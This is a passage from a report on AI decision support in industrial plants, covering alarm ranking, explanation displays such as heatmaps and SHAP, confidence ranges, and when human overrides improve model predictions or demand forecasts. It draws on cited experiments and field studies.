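The 70% figure is widely quoted, but it is hard to apply in a plant. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, went back to the same kind of experiments to look for a valid criterion for software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. They noted that this software could appear very accurate or very inaccurate depending on the method of analysis. The compressor model has the same problem. It is 95% reliable if the plant counts every shift, but 1.9%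 reliable if the plant counts only the warnings. The two figures are closer in laboratory tasks because these usually contain many more faults than a plant does. A system that a supplier quotes as 95% reliable may therefore easily exceed the 70% threshold and still give operators a stream of warnings that are nearly all false.

### Adding alerts or organising them

Software can also help operators manage the alarms they already have. Grouping puts alarms that share a cause under one heading, so that a failed pump produces one line on the screen instead of thirty. Ranking keeps every alarm on the list but puts the most urgent at the top. Unlike a new monitoring model, neither method adds false warnings of its own. But software that puts an unrelated alarm in the wrong group, or ranks it too low, can hide a real problem, so it makes sense to keep safety-critical alarms visible regardless of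 how the software groups or ranks them.

Plants can often reduce the number of alarms without AI. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with alarms that repeat frequently and unnecessarily, because fixing a few of them can remove a large part of the total. It also suggests replaying the past month's or year's alarms to see what effect a proposed change would have had. The same method would work for a monitoring model. Before connecting it to the control room, the plant can run it on last year's data and count the warnings each shift would have received.

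Extra alerts can still be worthwhile if they prevent later alarms. An operator who corrects a falling pressure early may avoid a dozen alarms further down the process. Researchers tested both ranked alarms and AI advice on the formaldehyde simulator, and their results offer some evidence on this.

### Ranked alarms and AI advice on the formaldehyde simulator

*Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in four groups of 23. The first group had unranked alarms and paper procedures. The second had ranked alarms and paper procedures, and the third had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had the same setup as the third, plus AI advice. Each person faced the simulator's three faults in scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. The third scenario, in which the reactor could overheat, included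 an alarm flood.

In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared the groups using data from 87 of the participants. They found that ranking the alarms made little difference in the two easier scenarios, but in the flood it significantly reduced the number of people who let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.034). People with ranked alarms also kept the temperature under control for longer. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen had few clear effects, apart from a faster response in the first scenario.

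The AI advice showed the opposite pattern. In the first two scenarios, the group with the advice reacted sooner, recovered the tank pressure faster and set off fewer alarms than the group with on-screen procedures alone, so the advice prevented some later alarms. In the flood, the group with the advice acknowledged more alarms but did not do significantly better on any other measure. Reactions were also quicker with the advice in the 48-person experiment described earlier, but the two studies probably share participants, so the results do not independently confirm each other.

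*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024) reports that people with unranked alarms found the critical one by trial and error, sometimes after following the wrong procedure. During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but they all kept turning to the others, so a clear instruction did not remove the need for a shorter list.

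Several participants did not notice the AI advice immediately, and some skipped crucial steps while using it. The advice also repeated much of the on-screen procedures. People who tried to follow both at once sometimes thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI. Others used it only when they had no time to read a full procedure. The advice helped least when there was already too much on the screen, possibly because it gave participants one more thing to read.

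Amazu and colleagues questioned most groups at set times, around the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, but questioned the AI group straight after specific actions. If the 48-person experiment used the same timing, this may partly explain the lower situation awareness measured there.

### Predicting mistakes from logged behaviour

In their 2025 analysis, Amazu and colleagues also tested whether a plant's own records could be used to predict that an operator was about to fail. They used data that a control system can log without cameras or wearable sensors, such as the number of alarms, how many of them the operator acknowledged, which screens the operator opened and how long the response took. They trained two statistical models on these data, along with the scenario and the type of support, to predict whether each attempt would succeed.

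The better model, a network of linked probabilities, classified 89.5% of attempts correctly. Always predicting success would have been right about 72% of the time. The network correctly predicted 78% of the failures, and 84% of its predictions of failure were right. The number of alarms was the strongest predictor, followed by the scenario. Reaction time, which many studies treat as a main measure of performance, did not help predict the outcome.

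The link between alarms and failure is hard to interpret because causation can run both ways. Many alarms may overwhelm an operator, but an operator who makes the wrong adjustment also sets off more alarms. The alarm count covered the whole scenario, including any alarms that followed a mistake. To show that a model using alarm counts can predict failure early enough to be useful, researchers would have to test it on data from the first few minutes only.

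The two models also disagree about what helps in a flood. The table gives their estimated probabilities of success in the third scenario.

| Support | Probability network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Unranked alarms, paper procedures | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Ranked alarms, paper procedures | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| The same, with AI advice | 0.31 | 0.45 |

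In the network, ranked alarms with paper procedures work best and AI advice lowers the chance of success, whereas in the regression each addition helps. However, the regression appears to treat the groups as a scale from one to four with a single coefficient, so its estimates rise or fall steadily from group to group and could hardly have shown a peak at the second. The direct comparisons support only the conclusion that ranking alarms reduced failures during the flood. The later differences, between paper and screen and between procedures with and without AI, were not significant.

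A plant that used such a model to warn a supervisor would face the base-rate problem again. In the simulator, more than a quarter of the attempts failed, and 84% of the network's predictions of failure were right. If trained operators failed in only one upset out of 100 and the network kept the same error rates, about 12% of those predictions would be right.

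## Do explanations help operators catch wrong predictions?

Explanations help people catch a model's mistakes mainly when they point to something a person can check, such as one corner of a circuit board. Explanations that give people nothing to check tend to make them agree with the model more often, including when it is wrong. More agreement does not help an operator who gets fifty false warnings for every real one and needs to tell them apart. The evidence is much better for images than for sensor readings and forecasts, which are harder to judge by eye.

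### What a screen can show besides the prediction

The simplest addition is a confidence score, a number for how likely the prediction is to be right. Most classification models already calculate something like this. The score is calibrated if, for example, faults follow about 80 of every 100 warnings scored at 80%. Many scores are not calibrated. The compressor model catches 95% of faults, but fewer than 2% of its warnings are real, so showing "95%" next to a warning would be badly misleading. Even a calibrated score only describes a group of similar cases, and gives the operator no reason to think this particular bearing is one of the healthy ones.

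For a forecast, the equivalent is a range, or prediction interval. *pintervals* (2026) describes a software package for calculating such ranges and lists several methods, including resampling past errors and conformal prediction. Suppose a model forecasts that a plant will use 420 megawatt-hours tomorrow. The simplest form of conformal prediction compares the model's forecasts with actual use on, say, 100 past days outside the training data, and finds the error size that was exceeded on only about one day in ten. If that error was 30 megawatt-hours, the screen shows a range of 390 to 450.

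The true figure should fall within the range on about 90% of days, as long as the future resembles the past. But 90% is an average. If the plant runs an unusual product one day in nine, the range could contain the true figure on 95% of ordinary days but only 50% of unusual ones. The planner would see a range of the same width on both.

Feature importance shows which inputs mattered most. SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, estimates how far each input moved a prediction away from the model's average output. Suppose the compressor model's average risk score is 10 and tonight's is 70. SHAP might attribute 40 points to vibration, 25 to temperature and minus 5 to the load, which add up to the difference of 60. The minus sign means that the load moved the score towards normal. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026), a study of dairy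 processing, points out that a negative value doesn't mean the input makes the model less accurate.

These numbers describe the model, not the bearing, and they look more exact than they are. According to the review *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), explanation methods of this type assume that the inputs are partly independent, which is rarely true of sensor data. Vibration and temperature often rise together as a bearing wears, so the split between 40 and 25 is partly arbitrary.

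A heatmap does much the same for images by colouring the areas that contributed most to the model's result, or those that differ most from a faultless product. An inspector can see where to look, but not what is supposed to be wrong there.

Software can also look up past cases with similar readings, so that the operator can see how those cases turned out. This works best if the plant has recorded what technicians found when they opened the machine. However, similar readings can have different causes, and a plant that has had few failures will have few examples to show the operator.

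A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the readings that would have changed the prediction, such as "no warning if vibration were below 4.2". *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) compares counterfactuals with feature importance in the design of screens for the pulp and paper industry. Operators could easily mistake a counterfactual for advice. For example, an operator might reduce a compressor's load to bring the vibration below 4.2, which could end the warning while its bearing keeps wearing out.

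Finally, the supplier or the plant can state the model's known limits, for example that its training data covered only loads above 60%. An operator running the compressor at 50% load would then know to be more sceptical of the model's predictions, although knowing the limits does not show that a given prediction is wrong. People have to compile these limits from tests and past errors and keep them up to date.

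### Circuit boards at Siemens

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested heatmaps on people who inspect products for a living. In summer 2021 they recruited 56 people at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, which was everyone available on one shift. Six ran out of time, and the researchers excluded two others for obvious misbehaviour, such as approving every product. The remaining 48 had worked for nearly 14 years on average.

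Each of them judged the same 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing component, for a total of 9,600 assessments. They had 35 minutes and used an interface modelled on the factory's own. An AI model gave every image a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told participants that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but did not tell them how accurate it was. They randomly assigned people to see the score alone or the score with a heatmap of the suspected defect.

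The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. Someone who approved everything would be right on 86% of the images but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

| Measure | Score alone | Score and heatmap | AI by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
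| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Despite their experience, people who saw only the score did worse than the AI by itself. Of the participants who saw the heatmap, 73% beat the AI. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

The heatmap helped people catch wrong predictions, but there were very few to catch. The AI's results imply that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards, passing two defective ones and flagging three good ones. It works out that people overruled 95 of 110 wrong predictions with the score alone and 126 of 130 with the heatmap. The difference is statistically significant, but it comes from the same five images shown to everyone.

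Most of the improvement came from participants overruling fewer correct predictions. The average participant overruled about 13 of the 195 correct predictions with the score alone, compared with about 3 with the heatmap. The number of wrong predictions they followed fell only from about 0.7 to 0.2 per person. People with heatmaps caught no more defects overall than the AI by itself. They nearly always caught the two that the AI had missed, but approved about two other defective boards that it had flagged. They did better than the AI because they rejected fewer good boards.

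The heatmap probably helps because the inspector can look at the coloured area and see whether a component is missing. This check may not require expertise. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people recruited online, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, almost as much as the 7.7 points in the factory.

No group inspected the boards without AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether the score alone was better or worse than no help. Defects were also much more common than in the participants' normal work, at 14% of the images. On a real line, inspectors might check the coloured areas less carefully after weeks of finding nothing.

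### Radiologists with the same kind of help

In a second experiment in the same paper, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The AI's balanced accuracy was 82.2%, lower than at Siemens. As at Siemens, heatmaps improved the balanced accuracy of the people using the AI, here from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists with heatmaps followed 82.1% of the AI's correct predictions, compared with 72.4% for those without, but they overruled fewer of the wrong ones, 50.8% compared with 57.7%.

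Overall accuracy still rose because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 images. With the heatmap, each radiologist correctly judged, on average, about four more of the images the AI got right and a third of an image fewer of those it got wrong. Senoner and colleagues do not report whether radiologists overruled significantly fewer wrong predictions, so the drop may be chance. Still, their general conclusion that heatmaps help people overrule wrong predictions rests on the factory experiment alone. Overall accuracy would not have shown this difference between the two experiments.

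One plausible reason is that a missing component is obvious once you look in the right place, while a faint shadow on a lung remains ambiguous. Colouring the shadow may make it look more suspicious without helping the radiologist decide what it is.

### When the highlight is in the wrong place

In both experiments, the heatmaps came from working AI models, so the researchers could not choose when they were misleading. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, controlled this by simulating the AI and placing its highlights by hand. In each of their two experiments, 30 people from a university's participant pool inspected photographs of a mould containing 81 chocolate bars. A message first told them whether the AI had found a fault, and they then had five seconds to decide for themselves. In half of the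 AI-assisted trials, a red box also marked any fault the AI had reported.

The AI's decisions were right in 80% of trials. It missed a fault in 10% and reported one in a faultless mould in 10%. In one trial in ten, the AI correctly reported a fault but the box marked an intact bar elsewhere. The first experiment used six types of fault, some easy to see. The second used only fractures, the hardest type, and gave the following shares of wrong decisions.

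| Situation | Message alone | Message and box |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds the fault, box in the right place | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| AI finds the fault, box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| AI misses the fault, no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| No fault, AI reports none, no box | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| No fault, AI reports one, box on an intact bar | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the first two differences are significant. A box in the right place almost eliminated errors, while a box in the wrong place nearly doubled them. Over all trials, errors fell from 24.3% to 12.5%, because most boxes were in the right place.

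Eye tracking shows how the misplaced boxes caused errors. Participants looked at the box, found an intact bar, and spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould instead of 2.6. They looked at the actual fault in 54% of these trials, compared with 75% without a box. Many then decided that the AI was wrong and passed a faulty mould. This is the opposite of automation bias, because accepting the AI's decision would have been correct. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) summarises earlier research on image classification that found a similar effect, in which implausible explanations led people to underestimate the system's accuracy.

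The same reasoning worked well when the AI reported a fault that did not exist. Participants saw that the bar in the box was intact and decided a second faster, without making more errors. So a box that shows no fault can mean that the prediction is wrong or that only the explanation is wrong, and an inspector can't tell which without searching the rest of the mould.

Misplaced boxes did more harm when the fault was hard to see. In the first experiment, which mixed easy and difficult faults, they raised errors from 17.2% to 27.4%. The benefit of correct boxes was smaller there too, at 14 percentage points instead of 31. Müller and colleagues also point out that people with a misplaced box lost the benefit of a correct message but did no worse than when the AI missed the fault altogether.

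This gives a rough idea of how accurate the highlights need to be. In the second experiment, correct boxes prevented 30.8 errors per 100 detected faults, and misplaced boxes caused 24.8. If people kept behaving the same way, the boxes would prevent more errors than they caused as long as fewer than about 55% were misplaced. But people would be unlikely to keep relying on boxes that were wrong half the time, and a reduction in average errors matters little if the faults with misplaced boxes are the dangerous ones.

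Two-thirds of the moulds in the experiments had a fault, far more than on most production lines, and the participants were not inspectors. Highlights in a real plant may also be misplaced more or less often than those in the experiments. Different explanation methods applied to the same classifier can mark very different areas, so a plant should check a sample of highlights against known defects as well as measuring the classifier's accuracy. It should also warn inspectors that an empty highlight doesn't prove the product is good.

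### Sensor readings and forecasts

An inspector can see a fracture, but nobody can see whether a bearing will fail within eight hours or whether customers will order less next month. According to *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a review of counterfactuals, time series are also harder to read than images, and most research on explaining them has focused on algorithms rather than users.

An explanation can describe the model accurately without helping an operator judge the prediction. In the dairy study, the researchers defined the machine's condition by a threshold on the strength of its vibration, and gave the model that measurement as an input. One model classified all 258 test records correctly, and the explanations showed that it relied on vibration. One direction of vibration mattered most because of how the sensor was mounted. These findings would not help an operator decide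 whether the machine was wearing out.

*Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis* applied heatmaps to spectrograms, which are pictures of how a vibration's frequencies change over time. The networks had learned the characteristics of the test rig rather than general signs of a bearing defect. Finding this out before a model goes into service is valuable, but it took specialists who altered the signals and compared the results. An operator looking at one of these heatmaps would see coloured frequencies and probably not suspect anything. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (2023) argues that standard feature importance often gives experts little insight, and proposes a version designed for bearing faults.

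The choice of explanation method also matters. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) compared several methods on test data in which the researchers knew which parts of the signal determined the answer. One older method marked much larger areas than necessary, while the researchers' own method focused on the right peaks. Two suppliers using different methods could therefore explain the same warning differently, and real plant data usually has no known answer against which to check their explanations.

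Few experiments have tested whether explanations of sensor data or forecasts help plant operators catch errors, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks. *Perceived System Predictability* cites one encouraging experiment, in which explanations helped people estimate whether a stock-price model's predictions were correct. The result is useful here because people cannot check a future price by looking at it, just as operators cannot check a plant forecast that way.

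Other results look more like the radiologists'. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of AI advice and measured appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. With explanations, people followed advice more often overall, and the increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

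Averages across studies are hard to interpret. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation. It also found that people and AI together did not generally outperform the better of the two working alone. Explanations could improve people's performance simply by persuading them to accept more answers from an AI that was better than they were. The plant would benefit from that, but its operators would not be any better at catching the model's wrong predictions.

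### Do confidence displays work any better?

In principle, a calibrated probability is more useful to an operator than a list of important inputs, because the operator can use it directly in the earlier calculation of whether a check is worth making. They could accept the predictions that are likely to be correct and check the doubtful ones.

People don't necessarily use a graded score to decide which predictions to check closely. The Siemens quality score was graded rather than pass or fail, so participants could have concentrated on boards with scores near 90, but the group that had only this score still did worse than the AI. This is weak evidence about confidence displays in general, because the researchers did not compare the score with a plain pass-or-fail message or tell participants how often a given score had been right.

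*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that displays of uncertainty and explanations had both positive and negative effects. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider it unclear how useful ranges and other sets of possible outcomes are for decisions, because a guarantee of average coverage is hard to relate to what people want and how they decide. In the energy forecast above, for example, a planner may need to know the chance that consumption will exceed 440 megawatt-hours, the point at which a demand charge rises. A range of 390 to 450 doesn't give that chance, and a planner who treats the upper end as the likely outcome may move production unnecessarily.

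Ranges are still worth showing, because a single figure hides the uncertainty. The plant can also check the ranges against its own records by counting how often the actual value fell outside them, separately for ordinary and unusual days. A confidence display gives operators a reason to check some predictions more closely than others, but they still need information to check those predictions against.

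### Giving operators something to check

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) supports this with a reanalysis of two experiments in which AI helped people judge texts. Most of the potential value of an explanation came from helping people use information that was already in the text. Using that information well could have improved accuracy by roughly 10% in one experiment and 15% in the other, compared with having only the AI's prediction.

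For the compressor, the explanation "vibration contributed 40 points" gives the operator nothing to verify. A much more useful message would identify the bearing, show that its temperature had risen six degrees in three hours at constant load, and give the normal range for that load. A technician could then check the reading with a separate instrument, and the operator could check whether the load was constant. If the message added that one of the last 50 such warnings had led to a repair, the operator would also know not to cut production before checking.

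Several recent designs follow this approach. The system in *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (Risca, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) translates the output of several anomaly detectors into readable conditions on sensor values, which an analyst can inspect and correct. The conditions come from a simpler model that only approximates the detectors, so they may not give the real reason for an alert. The researchers tested the system on 260,000 events from an industrial process, but these included only three abnormal episodes, too few to show how often the conditions would mislead an analyst.

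*ContextBuddy* (2025), a tool for investigating computer security alerts, puts SHAP explanations next to historical statistics calculated without AI, so that users can question the explanations. A plant could do the same by showing each reading's usual value for the same product and load. Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025), in *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, suggest that when the AI is unsure, an inspection screen could show similar cases that both the AI and human inspectors have labelled. They have not yet tested this. They also warn of "explanation fatigue", in which users shown too many explanations start to ignore them, and would leave out explanations that users no longer need.

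Operators may not ask for the information that would help them check a recommendation. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), experts reviewing explanations of recommended process settings skipped the detailed breakdowns and went straight to the recommendation. They found raw SHAP values unhelpful and preferred "73% of max speed" to a figure in technical units. The researchers therefore put a one-sentence summary first. This suits a busy control room, but an operator who reads only the recommendation is in the same position as the Siemens workers who had no heatmap. The summary should include at least one fact the operator can check.

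Explanations written by language models need particular care because they read well whether or not they are true. *FaultExplainer* (2024) used two OpenAI models from that year to explain faults in a chemical process. The explanations were plausible and actionable, but occasionally contained hallucinations. Current models are much better, but an operator still can't judge an explanation by how convincing it sounds. Making explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of people who saw only a prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who saw neutral explanations and lower among those who saw explanations designed to persuade.

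One remedy is to restrict what the language model can write. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes a maintenance assistant, already in use, that assembles evidence by fixed rules before a language model explains it. Other rules then remove conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. Operators can trace the explanation to a sensor reading or a maintenance record.

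Whether people look at the evidence may also depend on how much they trust the system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were willing to rely on the AI used its explanations more often, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to rely on the AI less. These correlations do not show whether evidence makes people more cautious or cautious people are more likely to look for it.

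Explanations that only raise trust can still help where operators reject good advice. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), a review, reports that operators sometimes switch off advanced process control because they do not fully understand or trust it. It also describes findings that explanations made people decide faster and trust automation more. But at a plant where operators already accept nearly every prediction, more trust and faster decisions could lead them to stop making the few checks they still make.

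## When do human overrides improve a forecast?

Overrides make a model's predictions more accurate only if people reject enough wrong ones to outweigh the correct ones they reject by mistake. This gets harder as the model improves, because fewer of its predictions are wrong. In companies' records of demand forecasts, human adjustments have improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of products. Adjustments tend to help when someone knows a specific fact that the model lacks, and to do harm when people make them out of optimism or under pressure from colleagues.

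### The break-even point

Take a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a circuit board is defective, and assume that both kinds of mistake cost the same. Let e be the model's error rate, h the share of its wrong predictions that people overrule, and f the share of its correct predictions that they overrule. With only two possible answers, overruling a wrong prediction always makes it right and overruling a correct one always makes it wrong. People therefore correct a share e × h of all predictions and spoil a share (1 − e) × f. Overriding helps only if

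e × h > (1 − e) × f

Human overrides improve a forecast when they correct more errors than they introduce. If a model's error rate is e, and operators correct a share h of its wrong predictions but wrongly override a share f of its correct ones, the error rate after overrides is e × (1 − h) + (1 − e) × f. This equals the model's own error rate when e = f / (h + f). If the model's error rate is below this break-even point, the plant would make fewer mistakes by accepting every prediction.

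Senoner and colleagues measured both shares at the Siemens factory, where some inspectors saw only the AI's quality score and others also saw a heatmap.

| | Score alone | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions overruled (h) | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Correct predictions overruled (f) | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Break-even error rate of the model | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Final error rate if the model is wrong 5% of the time | 6.9% | 1.5% |

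If a model is wrong 5% of the time, inspectors who saw only the score would add errors, while those who had heatmaps would remove more than two-thirds of the model's errors. Even if the score-only inspectors caught every wrong prediction, their final error rate would be 6.2% because they would override some correct predictions.

The calculation assumes that h and f stay the same when the model's error rate changes, which is doubtful. Senoner and colleagues measured them with an AI that was wrong on only 2.5% of the boards. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, warns that a rise in false positives might change how much people rely on a decision aid. A better model could also make inspectors less watchful, which would lower h. A plant that updates its model should therefore measure h and f again.

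### When one mistake costs more than the other

The loss from overruling a correct prediction rarely equals the loss avoided by overruling a wrong one. If k is the first loss divided by the second, the condition becomes e × h > k × (1 − e) × f. When k is 5, the break-even error rate with heatmaps rises from 1.4% to 6.7%.

Since k depends on what the model predicted, the plant must calculate it separately for warnings and for all-clears. Suppose overruling a false compressor warning saves 3.6 hours of production and overruling a real one loses 72, so that k is 20. At the model's original threshold, 98% of warnings are false, and an operator would save production even by rejecting warnings at random. At the highest threshold considered earlier, 63% are false. To save production there, the operator has to be about 12 times as likely to overrule a false warning as a real one, and that requires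 good evidence about the bearing.

Senoner and colleagues' results show how much the costs can matter. The next table gives the average number of mistakes per person, calculated from the published rates. The 200 boards included 28 defective ones, and the 50 X-rays included seven with a lesion.

| Task | Who decides | Faults or lesions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | AI alone | 2 | 3 |
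| Circuit boards | Inspector with score | 5 | 8 |
| Circuit boards | Inspector with heatmap | 2 | 1 |
| Chest X-rays | AI alone | 2 | 3 |
| Chest X-rays | Radiologist with score | 0.7 | 14 |
| Chest X-rays | Radiologist with heatmap | 0.7 | 10 |

The inspectors who saw only a score made more mistakes of both kinds than the AI, so their overrides can't be justified however the two kinds are weighted. The radiologists also made more mistakes in total than the AI, but they missed fewer lesions. With heatmaps, they raised about five extra false alarms for each additional lesion they found. This is worthwhile if missing a lesion is more than five times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan.

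### Adjusting a number

Forecasts of demand or energy use are almost never exactly right, so an override improves a forecast if it brings it closer to the true figure. This happens when the override goes in the right direction and is less than twice the change needed. Suppose a model forecasts that a plant will use 420 megawatt-hours tomorrow and the true figure is 440. If a planner raises the forecast to 450, the error halves from 20 to 10, but raising it to 470 increases the error to 30, even though the direction is right.

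For *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) collected about 66,000 forecasts for 1,536 products from three manufacturers (of medicines, food and household products) and a retailer. In each company, software forecast sales for the next period, and forecasting, marketing, sales and production staff then met to decide which figures to change. The manufacturers, which forecast monthly, adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer, which forecast weekly, adjusted 14% in one product group and 8% in another.

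The table shows the median error, as a percentage of actual sales, for the forecasts that people adjusted.

| Company and direction | Software forecast | After adjustment | Adjusted in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upwards | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downwards | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upwards | 21.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downwards | 25.0% | 20.9% | 20.5% |

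Downward adjustments helped both the manufacturers and the retailer. The manufacturers' upward adjustments reduced the median error but raised the average error from 29.1% to 39.6%, because a few very large mistakes outweighed many small improvements. The retailer's upward adjustments were about as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one, and they doubled the median error. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), the final version of the study, also found that upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy, and attributed this to a general bias towards optimism.

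At the manufacturers, a third of the adjustments that followed a wrong one were also wrong, which suggests that poor timing does not fully explain the errors. If a planner correctly expected a promotion to raise sales but put it a month too early, the next month's adjustment should usually be right.

Larger adjustments went in the right direction more often than smaller ones. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, the larger half went the right way 74% of the time, compared with 55% for the smaller half. Fildes and colleagues take size as a sign of how reliable the planner thought the information was. When the researchers tested a ban on small adjustments using later data, it did not help. Small downward changes were often useful even though they didn't go far enough, and the ban left the damaging large increases in place.

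Halving every adjustment worked better for increases than for decreases, where it worked badly. The most reliable remedy was a statistical model that estimated how much weight to give each company's adjustments. On the manufacturers' later upward adjustments, it cut the average error from 42.5% to 32.9%. The software's original forecasts had an average error of 32.3%, so by that measure the model removed nearly all the error the adjustments had added but did not improve on the software. By median error, it did slightly better than the software.

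These companies also had weak software to improve on. For the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales gave a smaller median error than either the software's forecasts or the adjusted ones. A planner can improve a poor baseline forecast without special knowledge, but will find it harder to improve one from a good machine-learning model. The retailer's staff also often confused a forecast of demand with a decision about how much to stock, which probably explains much of their bias. A plant can avoid this by recording the expected demand and the safety margin as separate numbers.

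In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies using a common framework. Human adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of products, though results differed between datasets. A company would therefore need its own records to know which of its adjustments are worth the effort.

### What people know that the model does not

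The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified override. A formula may predict very reliably that a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Such facts are common in plants. A planner may know that a furnace will be down for repairs tomorrow, although the energy model, trained on normal days, has no record of it. An operator may know that a new batch of raw material is wetter than usual, so a dryer will draw more power even though nothing is wrong with it.

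The two cases differ in how much the person can work out. A planner who knows the furnace's usual consumption can find the size of the correction by subtraction. The operator with the wet material knows the direction of the change but has to guess its size, and could easily overshoot. Promotions are similar. Fildes and colleagues found that promotions were the main reason for adjustments at most of the companies they studied, along with price changes, the weather and stock levels.

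A lack of data can also justify an override. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which summarises field data from a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when there was little historical data or the environment was very uncertain. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023), which describes a field experiment on demand forecasts for about 1,888 retail products, also treats uncertainty as a critical factor, along with the forecast horizon. In a factory, the equivalent would be a new product or a newly rebuilt line, where the model has few comparable days to learn from.

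Most of the recent field evidence comes from retail and logistics rather than manufacturing, but a 2026 dispute at Amazon concerned staff allocation, which factories also have to plan. According to HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, which draws on Business Insider's reporting, warehouse managers complained that the software withdrew workers after brief dips in the number of packages, even though work might pick up again minutes later, and that it ignored differences in what individual workers could physically do. People on the floor can observe such details, which were apparently unavailable to the software. But BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* describes managers using loopholes to add staff hours because they feared for their own area's productivity. Even if a manager is right about that area, the override can make the warehouse as a whole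 less efficient.

Amazon's internal documents proposed stricter enforcement of the algorithm's staffing recommendations, partly because the company could not otherwise measure their accuracy. Amazon replied that it was only testing the system at a few US sites and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. Overrides do make a staffing algorithm's accuracy hard to measure, because nobody sees how the day would have gone under the rejected plan. A plant can still compare an original demand forecast with the orders that arrive, even if a planner changed the forecast.

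In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm chose a box for each order and prescribed how to fill it. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time overall. Some did so because they had information that led to a better solution, while others found the prescribed arrangement too difficult or did not want to follow it exactly.

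The researchers wrote a new algorithm that predicted when workers were likely to switch to a larger box and adjusted its recommendations for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new version. For the targeted packages, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time fell by 4.5%. If operators keep overriding the same kind of recommendation, managers should therefore consider whether it is practical before blaming the operators.

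### Overriding without a good reason

People also adjust forecasts when they have no information beyond what the model uses. Fildes and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which participants saw patterns in random variation and adjusted forecasts to fit them. In one, by Lim and O'Connor (1995), people kept adjusting even though a display showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Feedback alone may therefore not be enough to stop bad overrides.

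Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it would do better than the person's own judgement. It is the opposite of the automation bias described earlier, but both can occur in the same plant. For example, an operator may reject a demand forecast that looks odd but accept a fault diagnosis without reading it. A recent forecasting error can encourage algorithm aversion. Fildes and Goodwin list a large error in the previous forecast among the reasons why planners adjust the next one. This adjustment makes sense if the cause of the error persists, such as a lost customer, but not if the error came from a single unusual week.

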